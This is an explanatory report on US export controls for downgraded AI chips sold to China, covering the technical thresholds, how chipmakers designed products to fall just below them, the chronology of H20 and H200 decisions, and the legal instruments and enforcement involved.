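# Export controls on downgraded AI chips: how sellers, buyers and resale markets respond, and how the rules are enforced

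## Downgraded AI chips and the rules they were built to satisfy

A downgraded AI chip is an AI processor whose maker has reduced its performance to comply with an export rule. The best-known examples are three chips that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, made for customers in China. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to meet the first US limits, set in October 2022, and the H20 to meet the tighter limits of October 2023. All three were legal to sell when they came out, but the US government later restricted them.

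The limits are set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls. In 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again within months, and then allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. By late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 too.

### What the chips do

Most AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic for AI models, are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw computer graphics. AI computation consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A GPU does many of these multiplications in parallel, which makes it more efficient at this work than an ordinary central processor (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2017 Nvidia began adding Tensor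 Cores, circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, using 64 multiply-and-add operations in each tick of the chip's clock.

A chip also works faster on shorter numbers, such as 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones. A speed figure is therefore hard to interpret without the bit length, so BIS multiplies the two and calls the result total processing performance (TPP).

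The processor has to fetch its numbers from memory, which has improved more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled their 16-bit speed about every 1.4 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth (how much data the chip can read each second) took more than three years to double. To narrow the gap, leading chips carry high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor.

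Developers use these chips for training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. In training, the developer feeds the model examples, measures how far its predictions miss, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes a lot of arithmetic. It also depends heavily on the interconnect, the links between chips, because many chips share the work and must keep exchanging results. In inference, a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that data, is therefore often the limit, and a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can still do well. The distinction between training and inference has blurred because developers now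 train models partly by having them attempt large numbers of problems, and each attempt is inference.

Buyers order chips by the thousand because these jobs are so large. Training a large model could plausibly take 10²⁵ operations. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H200 on 16-bit numbers, would need more than 300 years. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of rated speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, would finish in about a month. The largest models also don't fit in one chip's memory, and a popular service has to answer many users at once.

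A limit on each chip's performance does not limit a buyer's total computing power. A buyer with enough money, electricity and networking equipment can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chinese companies already do this with domestic chips. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* argues against selling them Nvidia's H200. It says they would probably link H200s into clusters that could rival Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though at a higher price. A per-chip limit works mainly by making the same computing power more expensive.

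### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The agency's Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a classification number. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the BIS rule of 7 October, added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. Entry 3A090 defines chips by technical measurements and names no products, so a manufacturer can design a new product to fall outside it.

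Listing a chip means that sellers need a licence to export it to certain destinations. Whether officials grant the licence depends on the review policy, which sets their starting position. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this policy for most applications to export the newly listed chips to China. Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200 applications from presumed denial to case-by-case review, though the H200 still needs a licence.

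Many of these chips are made outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H200, for example (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The US controls such goods through foreign direct product rules. An item made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. In October 2022 BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules, for advanced computing and for supercomputers. It also widened a third, which applies to particular companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions.

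A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to deliveries of controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent company (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023).

Rented chips were harder to control because a Chinese company that buys time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress in 2025 that physical export controls did not apply to such remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access only in November 2026. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from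 getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

### What the controls are for

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it sought to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. It described how China used such systems to speed up military planning and logistics, run calculations for weapons design, and track citizens. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) focused more on frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and on how they might improve cyber attacks, target recognition and battlefield decisions.

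Many of the buyers are commercial companies, but BIS justifies controls on the whole country by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. By this reasoning, the army may end up using a chip in an internet company's data centre, so a buyer's promise of civilian use gives little assurance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also had a commercial concern from early on. It wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to undercut US technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. By January 2026 it was using this concern to argue for sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said in the agency's announcement that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters add that money spent on Nvidia chips does not go to Huawei, China's leading chip designer.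 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term purpose more broadly than BIS did in 2022, as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, including civilian ones. Anyone judging a restriction has to choose among these aims, because a single sale can defeat one by adding to China's computing power and serve another by taking revenue from Huawei.

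Chips that comply with the rules become targets for new controls because the technical limits are only a proxy for the rules' purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot measure a chip's contribution to Chinese military power, so it measures quantities such as operations per second, and a designer can reduce those while keeping what the customer needs. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it combined fast processing with a fast interconnect, so Nvidia slowed the interconnect in the A800 and H800 and left the speed of AI arithmetic unchanged. A year later, BIS wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those under control.

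BIS then dropped the interconnect test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not assemble the same power from more, smaller chips. Dropping the interconnect test was enough to capture the A800 and H800, since both were as fast at AI arithmetic as the chips BIS had already stopped, although officials said the density limit would capture them, Export Compliance Daily reported. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes as specially designed to meet the US limits. Its arithmetic was far slower but its memory was still fast, which made it good for inference but poor for training.

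Strong demand for a compliant chip is awkward for its maker, because it suggests that the limit misses something customers value and strengthens the case for changing it. But demand alone is weak evidence, because customers also buy mediocre chips when they can get nothing better, and BIS deliberately left some room below the limit.

### The H200 and the sequence of decisions

The H200 is a standard product of Nvidia's Hopper generation, not a chip built for China. The United States barred it from China until December 2025, when it was already two years old, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The permission to sell it there also covered the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The January 2026 rule works against chips made specially for China. It applies only to products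 already on sale in the United States and caps shipments to China at half of what American customers have received, so the cap for a China-only chip would be zero.

The H200 replaced the downgraded chip as the weaker product permitted for sale. It is weaker because it is a generation behind Blackwell, but it is much closer to the leading chips than the H20 was. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change in policy cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, though the H200, which they count as uncontrolled, still requires a licence.

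The H200 was slow to reach China even after exports were permitted. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). These were therefore the first sizable deliveries, though some chips had been exported earlier.

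The main decisions up to 19 November 2026 were these:

| Date | Chip | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | A800, H800 | BIS imposes the first limits; Nvidia then makes these two chips to comply with them | Bureau of Industry and Security; Export Compliance Daily |
| October 2023 | H20 | BIS tightens the limits and catches the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the H20 to fit | Bureau of Industry and Security; Becher |
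| April 2025 | H20 | The US government imposes a licence requirement, which halts sales | Becher |
| July and August 2025 | H20 | The government reverses course and allows sales in return for a share of revenue | Atlantic Council |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy it | JD Supra |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 | BIS moves licence applications to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
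| August 2026 | H200 | News outlets report the first sizeable deliveries to China | TechRepublic |
| 17 November 2026 | Hopper chips, including the H200 | Nvidia says it no longer ships them to China | AsiaOne |
| 19 November 2026 | Controlled chips in data centres worldwide | The rule on remote access takes effect | Morrison Foerster |

The two November events happened within days of each other, but no public record connects them. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing had been restricting H200 imports for its own reasons, and this is at least as likely to explain the halt.

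### What an official or analyst has to work out

An official who wants to restrict a chip that is now legal to sell must first work out which chips the rule will cover and what a designer could still offer just within its limits. The official then chooses a legal instrument, which could be a new threshold, a letter to one company, a different review policy, or permission in exchange for payment.

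Sellers may respond to each choice by redesigning the chip, and they may also lobby. The H200 decision followed months of pressure from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AsiaOne reported. Buyers may switch to domestic chips or stock up before a rule takes effect. BIS cited the risk of stockpiling to defend its haste in 2022, arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese users stockpile parts for supercomputers. The buyers' own government may also respond. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, China's Cyberspace Administration banned Chinese firms from buying the chip, according to the Atlantic Council.

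Some computing power will reach China despite the controls. How much depends on how many chips are smuggled or resold, how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, and how quickly investigators can find and prove violations. On the morning of the H200 announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston publicised the disruption of an operation to smuggle that chip to China. In 2024, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and ABC News described a criminal investigation still open in November 2026.

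The last question is how the restriction changed China's total computing power. The net loss is the computing power of the chips it kept out, minus whatever buyers gained because of it from stockpiles, domestic production, smuggling and rental. To estimate this effect in hindsight, an analyst compares the actual total, which is partly known, with an estimate of what it would have been without the restriction.

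## Deciding which chips a rule will catch

An export rule covers a chip when the chip's specifications cross the thresholds in the rule's text, so those thresholds also determine what manufacturers may still sell. Between October 2022 and January 2026, the United States set four groups of limits using four measurements: arithmetic speed, arithmetic speed per unit of chip area, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. No group restricted all four, and manufacturers designed their products for China around whatever the current limits did not restrict.

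### The four measurements

Del Sozzo and colleagues give the official formula for total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Advertised speeds already count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. So does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to the worked example in the 2022 rule, whose text is on the legal website Justia (2022).

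If a chip's total processing performance (TPP) differs by bit length, the highest value counts. TPP is calculated from the chip's theoretical peak speed, with every unit working at once. Under the 2022 rule, this is the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The speed must be for dense matrices. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a sparse matrix. On Nvidia's chips this doubles the advertised speed, so anyone calculating TPP from a sparse figure has to halve it first.

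Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its die, the piece of silicon that does the processing. The H100, the full-performance Nvidia chip that was downgraded to make the H800 and H20, has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between processor and memory, times the bits each line carries per second, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory with 1,024 lines each. At 6.25 billion bits a second per line, that comes to 4,800 gigabytes a second (GB/s). The January 2026 rule counts memory inside and outside the chip's package. If the processor reaches some memory through its interconnect, that traffic has to appear in one total or the other.

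Interconnect speed is the number of links, times the speed of each link in one direction, times two. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, has twelve links that carry 25 GB/s each way, or 600 GB/s in total. The A800 has eight, for 400 GB/s. The official figure also includes the chip's ordinary connection to its host computer, so it is somewhat higher than the advertised speed for links between chips.

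### What each set of limits left free

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect of 600 GB/s, so BIS appears to have set both thresholds just low enough to cover it. But a designer could avoid the rule by going below either threshold, and losing some links hurts a customer less than losing arithmetic performance. Like Nvidia, Intel cut the interconnect of its accelerator, the Gaudi 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market*. The rule did cover chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, so reducing the speed with a setting that the buyer could reverse would not have exempted a chip.

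The rule set no limit on the computing power of a chip whose links to other chips were slow enough, so the H800 could keep the H100's total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth either, because its interconnect figure excluded traffic to memory.

The October 2023 rule set up two tiers. The upper one takes in any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. That density is what a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would have on a die of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece. The lower tier covers two groups of chips with densities below 5.92:

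- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6
- those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Sellers could ship lower-tier chips to China under a licence exception if they first notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse it. BIS also exempted chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres, so that the rule would not come to cover consumer products as they improved.

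A designer could work out from these numbers that the best single-die chip outside both tiers has a TPP slightly under 2,400 and a very large die. Above a TPP of 2,400, the density has to stay below 1.6, which would take more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of the largest single die. Just below 2,400, the density has to stay under 3.2, which takes about 750 square millimetres and fits on one die.

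The H20 fits that description. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Nvidia made two smaller chips for China at the same time, the L20 and the L2. On their commonly listed specifications, the L20 performs 119.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 1,912, and its die of about 609 square millimetres gives a density of 3.14, just under 3.2. The L2 performs 96.5 trillion, for a TPP of 1,544. Its density is about 5.2, which would put it in the lower tier if its TPP reached 1,600. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density".

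Intel's two China versions of the Gaudi 3 match Nvidia's figure of 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, down 92 per cent from 1,835 trillion for the original, according to TechNode's *Intel reveals modified for China Gaudi 3 AI chips* (2024). But they keep the original's full 128 GB of memory and 3,700 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

The H20 benefited in the same way. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* listed it with 96 GB of memory and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. The 2023 rule had also dropped the interconnect test, so Nvidia could restore the speed of the links between chips. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* listed that speed as 900 GB/s, compared with 400 GB/s on the A800.

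Later rules restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese buyer could still get fast memory by buying an H20.

In April 2025 the government turned to bandwidth. Intel told Chinese clients that a chip would need a licence if it had memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, input-output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a total of at least 1,700 GB/s. investingLive's *Financial Times reports that Intel will need license to export AI chips* (2025) takes these numbers from a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) relies on the same reporting, so it does not independently confirm them. The thresholds describe what one company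 told its customers and should not be cited as the text of a published rule.

On those figures, the H20 was over the limit only because of its memory bandwidth, which was nearly three times the permitted amount. Its links, at 900 GB/s, were within the input-output limit.

Together with the 2023 thresholds, the April limits covered all four measurements. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used cheaper graphics memory, and press reports in 2025 gave its bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s. If that figure is right, the chip was 2 GB/s below the memory bandwidth limit, and the limit on total bandwidth left about 300 GB/s for its other connections. The rules still did not limit memory capacity or the number of chips a buyer could combine. Three of these chips have slightly more total memory bandwidth than one H20, though the buyer has to split the model across slower links. The density test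 makes it harder to get around the arithmetic limit by combining smaller chips, but the reported April limits include no similar test for bandwidth.

Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit stays under a presumption of denial. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, so it is about a quarter below each limit. The rule doesn't limit interconnect speed or memory capacity, but exporters must report both, and an American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment against the reported figures.

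AMD's MI325X comes much closer, with a TPP of about 20,900. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes the rule as "relatively narrowly tailored" to these two products.

| Product | Measurement | Limit | Product's figure | Distance below limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | Interconnect | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 33% |
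| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| Gaudi 3, China versions | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.8% |
| L2 | TPP | 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s (reported) | 0.1% |
| MI325X | TPP | 21,000 | about 20,900 | 0.4% |
| H200 | TPP | 21,000 | 15,832 | 25% |

The match between Intel's and Nvidia's chips is the best evidence here that companies design to the limit. The chips have different architectures, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that both perform 148 trillion operations. The MI325X is also close to a limit, but it was on sale before the January 2026 rule existed, so in that case officials fitted the limit to the chip.

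### Why one measure misleads

The pieces in which a language model writes its answer are called tokens, and the chip rereads the model's weights, or parameters, for each one. For a single user this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

If a model has 70 GB of weights and uses all of them for every token, an H20, which reads 4,000 GB/s, can produce at most 57 tokens a second. An H100 reads 3,350 GB/s and can produce at most 48, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high. The H20's lead of about 19 per cent is close to the figure from SemiAnalysis, which reported in 2023 that one of the new China chips was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

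The H20's lead over the H100 depends on how many users the chip serves at once. A chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, so memory traffic per user falls while the arithmetic per user stays the same. If the 70 GB model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, every token needs about 140 billion operations. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens, and reaches that limit with 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can perform enough operations for about 14,000 tokens a second.

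These are upper bounds, and the H100's would be hard to reach on a single chip because each user's conversation also takes up memory. After loading the weights, an H100 with 80 GB has only 10 GB left, compared with 26 GB on the H20. A company running a large service would spread the model over many chips, which eases the memory limit and allows it to use more of the H100's computing power.

TPP is the better guide to training performance. A training run that takes 10,000 H200s about a month would take the same number of H20s about six and a half months. An official who looked only at TPP would conclude that the H20 was a minor chip, which was about right for training but badly wrong for inference with few users.

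TPP can also exaggerate the difference between generations. The gap of 3.54 times that Del Sozzo and colleagues report between the H200 and Nvidia's B300, a leading Blackwell chip, compares each chip's best score. The B300 gets its best score on 4-bit numbers, which the H200's circuits cannot process directly. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank's assessment that warned against large sales, found no sign in December 2025 that leading companies were taking advantage of 4-bit arithmetic to train large models. By its figures, the B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Since a 4-bit operation counts for half as much towards TPP, the B300's TPP at 8 bits is two-thirds of its best score, and the gap to the H200 shrinks to about 2.4 times. If developers learn to train at 4 bits, 3.54 will be the right figure to use.

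These comparisons are all between single chips, but buyers build clusters, so they care about performance per dollar, provided they can link the chips well. IFP estimated that the H200 delivers 70 per cent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. On that estimate, a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster for roughly 50 per cent more money. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a wider gap, with the B300 offering 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200. Their use of the 4-bit score accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the rest of the disagreement presumably comes from prices, which Nvidia seldom publishes.

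IFP (2025) reported that the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China in 2025, would have half the B300's performance at half the price. A per-chip limit would treat it as half as capable, but a buyer with a fixed budget could order twice as many. Its TPP would be about 28,000, so it would fail the January 2026 test anyway.

Nvidia's marketing is also an unreliable guide to how chips compare. The company has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference, which makes the older chip look harmless. IFP found that this claim combined the best conditions for Blackwell with the worst for the H200 and ignored the difference in price. Per dollar, the two performed nearly equally on many inference tasks, and Blackwell led by up to five times on the tasks that suited it best.

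### Whether the limit should move

A fixed limit is easy to check, and companies can plan around it. It also becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve, without any further decision. If Nvidia's 16-bit speed keeps growing at its recent rate, a limit set at half the speed of the best chip would equal only an eighth of the best chip's speed within three years. That suited the Biden administration, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*).

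The drawback of a fixed limit is that it eventually has little to do with what the buyer lacks. IFP estimated that the H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, China's best chip in 2025. That implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C, five times the 2,400 limit that constrained the H20. By then, the limit was holding Nvidia well below its Chinese competitor in processing power per chip. But Huawei could make only a fraction of the chips the market wanted, so the limit still denied Chinese buyers some computing power.

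Washington lowered its limits in 2023 and again in 2025. Lowering a limit lets officials correct a mistake. They took the A800 and H800 off the market once they saw what the interconnect test had missed, and did the same to the H20 because of its memory. But sellers can't know whether a compliant design will stay legal long enough to pay for itself, and buyers who expect the limit to fall again have a reason to order early.

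The Trump administration instead favored a limit that rises as chips improve. When Under Secretary Kessler announced the January 2026 rule, he said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Phillips-Robins and Tan report a plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". At Nvidia's historical pace, a chip that old has about half the speed of the newest one. Officials can work out such a limit from public release dates, and it lets American companies keep selling to China while their newest chips stay a steady distance ahead of the ones they sell there. Its weakness is that the chips China is allowed to buy improve whenever Nvidia's do, even if Huawei makes no progress.

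Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, and Tan propose instead that the government allow sales of chips up to the performance of the latest chip that China makes in commercially relevant quantities. Prototypes would not count, so China could not raise the limit by unveiling one exceptional chip. American companies could compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not get better hardware just because American engineers had made progress.

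IFP's comparison implies a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 GB/s for the 910C. A limit matched to the 910C in both arithmetic speed and bandwidth would exclude the H200, as the proposal intends. It would also exclude the H20, which has a fifth of the 910C's arithmetic speed but 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth. "Latest" is ambiguous. The research group Epoch AI lists one version of Huawei's newer 950 chip at 1,600 GB/s and another, due in late 2026, at 4,000 GB/s. Depending on which version officials picked, the bandwidth limit could halve or rise to the H20's level.

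A larger objection is that China lacks quantity more than quality. IFP estimated that Chinese factories would produce between 1 and 4 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2025, and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. If so, even a chip no better than Huawei's adds to China's total when Nvidia can supply it in large numbers. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept this and would also cap volume. They put the American advantage in total computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest aiming for a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1. The January rule caps volume at half of American sales of the same chip, which could allow as many as 2 million H200s. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

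Any such ratio depends on disputed estimates. For 2025, the Trump administration put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips, and SemiAnalysis put its output at about 800,000. Officials would also need figures for smuggling, existing stocks and how long chips last. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce the estimate once a year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies are not set up for such commercial work, and that one bad estimate would let through or block a whole year of orders. They advise deciding in advance which mistake would be worse and setting the ratio accordingly. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement to whoever applies the rule. Matching the performance of individual chips requires far less information than matching national totals, and the cap provides most of the protection for the American lead.

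### How a badly placed limit shows itself

Any limit will attract products just below it, so their existence does not prove that the limit is in the wrong place. A more useful test compares how much the designer gave up on the regulated measure with how much the customer lost. Customers lost little with the A800 and H800. By late 2023, Chinese companies were using the H800 for training "without any significant problems", according to Tom's Hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and rewrote its software to make up for the slower links. The 2023 limits did hurt training, but the China versions of the Gaudi 3 kept all their memory bandwidth while losing 92 per cent of their arithmetic performance.

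A limit that is too low starts to cover gaming cards and other products that nobody is worried about, or leaves officials approving nearly every application. Chipmakers in the restricted country may also be selling chips above the limit in volume, in which case the rule mostly protects them from competition.

Officials can look for some of these problems before they publish a rule by designing the best chip the draft would allow and calculating its performance in training and inference. For example, the 2023 thresholds allowed a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 on a large die, with no limit on memory bandwidth or the number of links. With the memory already available on the H100's successors, that chip would run a 70 GB model for a single user faster than the H100.

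## Choosing the legal instrument

Once officials have decided which chips to worry about, they can choose among legal tools that range in severity from leaving a chip on sale to a ban that Congress writes into law. These tools differ mainly in how quickly they work and who can reverse them. Governments also combine them, as in the January 2026 terms for the H200, which included licence conditions, a cap and a tariff.

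| Instrument | Who makes it | How fast it takes effect | Who can undo it | Main legal weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the chip on sale | Nobody has to act | – | BIS, at any time | None |
| Licence with conditions | BIS | On publication, then case by case | BIS | Few grounds for a lawsuit |
| Revenue share | The White House and the seller | Once both agree | The President | Constitutional ban on export taxes; statutory ban on licence fees |
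| Tariff | The President | Within days | The President | May be an export tax in disguise |
| Cap on quantity | BIS | On publication, but it binds only when sales approach it | BIS | Few grounds for a lawsuit |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | The same day | BIS | May stretch a power meant for specific risks |
| Published rule | BIS, after consulting other departments | From the same day to about a month | BIS | Few grounds for a lawsuit |
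| Ban in statute | Congress and the President | Months or years to pass | Congress | Constitutional claims only |

Courts have little power over BIS. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take comments on proposed rules and lets companies challenge unreasonable rules in court. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company was unlikely to show a clear enough violation.

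### Leaving the chip on sale

The H20 stayed on sale from its launch until April 2025, although its specifications showed it was strong at inference. Leaving such a chip on sale has advantages because it avoids punishing a company for following the rules, keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, and gives officials time to see what buyers do with the chip.

If a government delays a restriction, it cannot recall the chips sold in the meantime, whereas it can lift a restriction later. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter in which the government stopped them. An official who is unsure about a chip should therefore consider how many more will be delivered with each month of delay.

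### Licences with conditions

Under the January 2026 rule, a seller who wants case-by-case review of an H200 application must certify a list of facts about the chip, the customer and the American market. Without those certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, the presumption of denial applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

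The American laboratory that tests each shipment must do the testing in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for each exporter using it until that exporter finds another.

The seller also certifies that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describes the physical security at the customer's site, and obtains an account of how the customer screens its own clients. If the customer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. Unless BIS agrees, the customer may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application.

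Another group of certifications protects American buyers. Exports must not delay any US customer's order for this chip or any other advanced chip the seller makes, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans.

Conditions let a government allow a sale it would otherwise have to refuse, but they require Nvidia to certify facts that a Chinese customer controls. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, warned exporters of "certification risk". BIS says it will routinely check the certifications using any methods it considers appropriate, but it is far harder for an American official to verify who is using a chip in China than for a laboratory in the United States to verify the chip's speed.

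Licensing decisions also depend heavily on officials' discretion, because the rule lists what an application must contain but gives no test for weighing a complete one. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy share the review, and a department that disagrees can appeal as far as the President. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that BIS staff came under pressure to speed up H200 approvals. This is one outlet's account, and it does not show that anyone approved a sale they should have refused. It is consistent with the rule's design, which lets senior officials change the pace of approvals, and perhaps the outcome, without changing the text.

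### Revenue shares and tariffs

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

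The arrangement faces two legal objections. First, the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the exporter used. A percentage of revenue also depends on value. Second, the Export Control Reform Act bars any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

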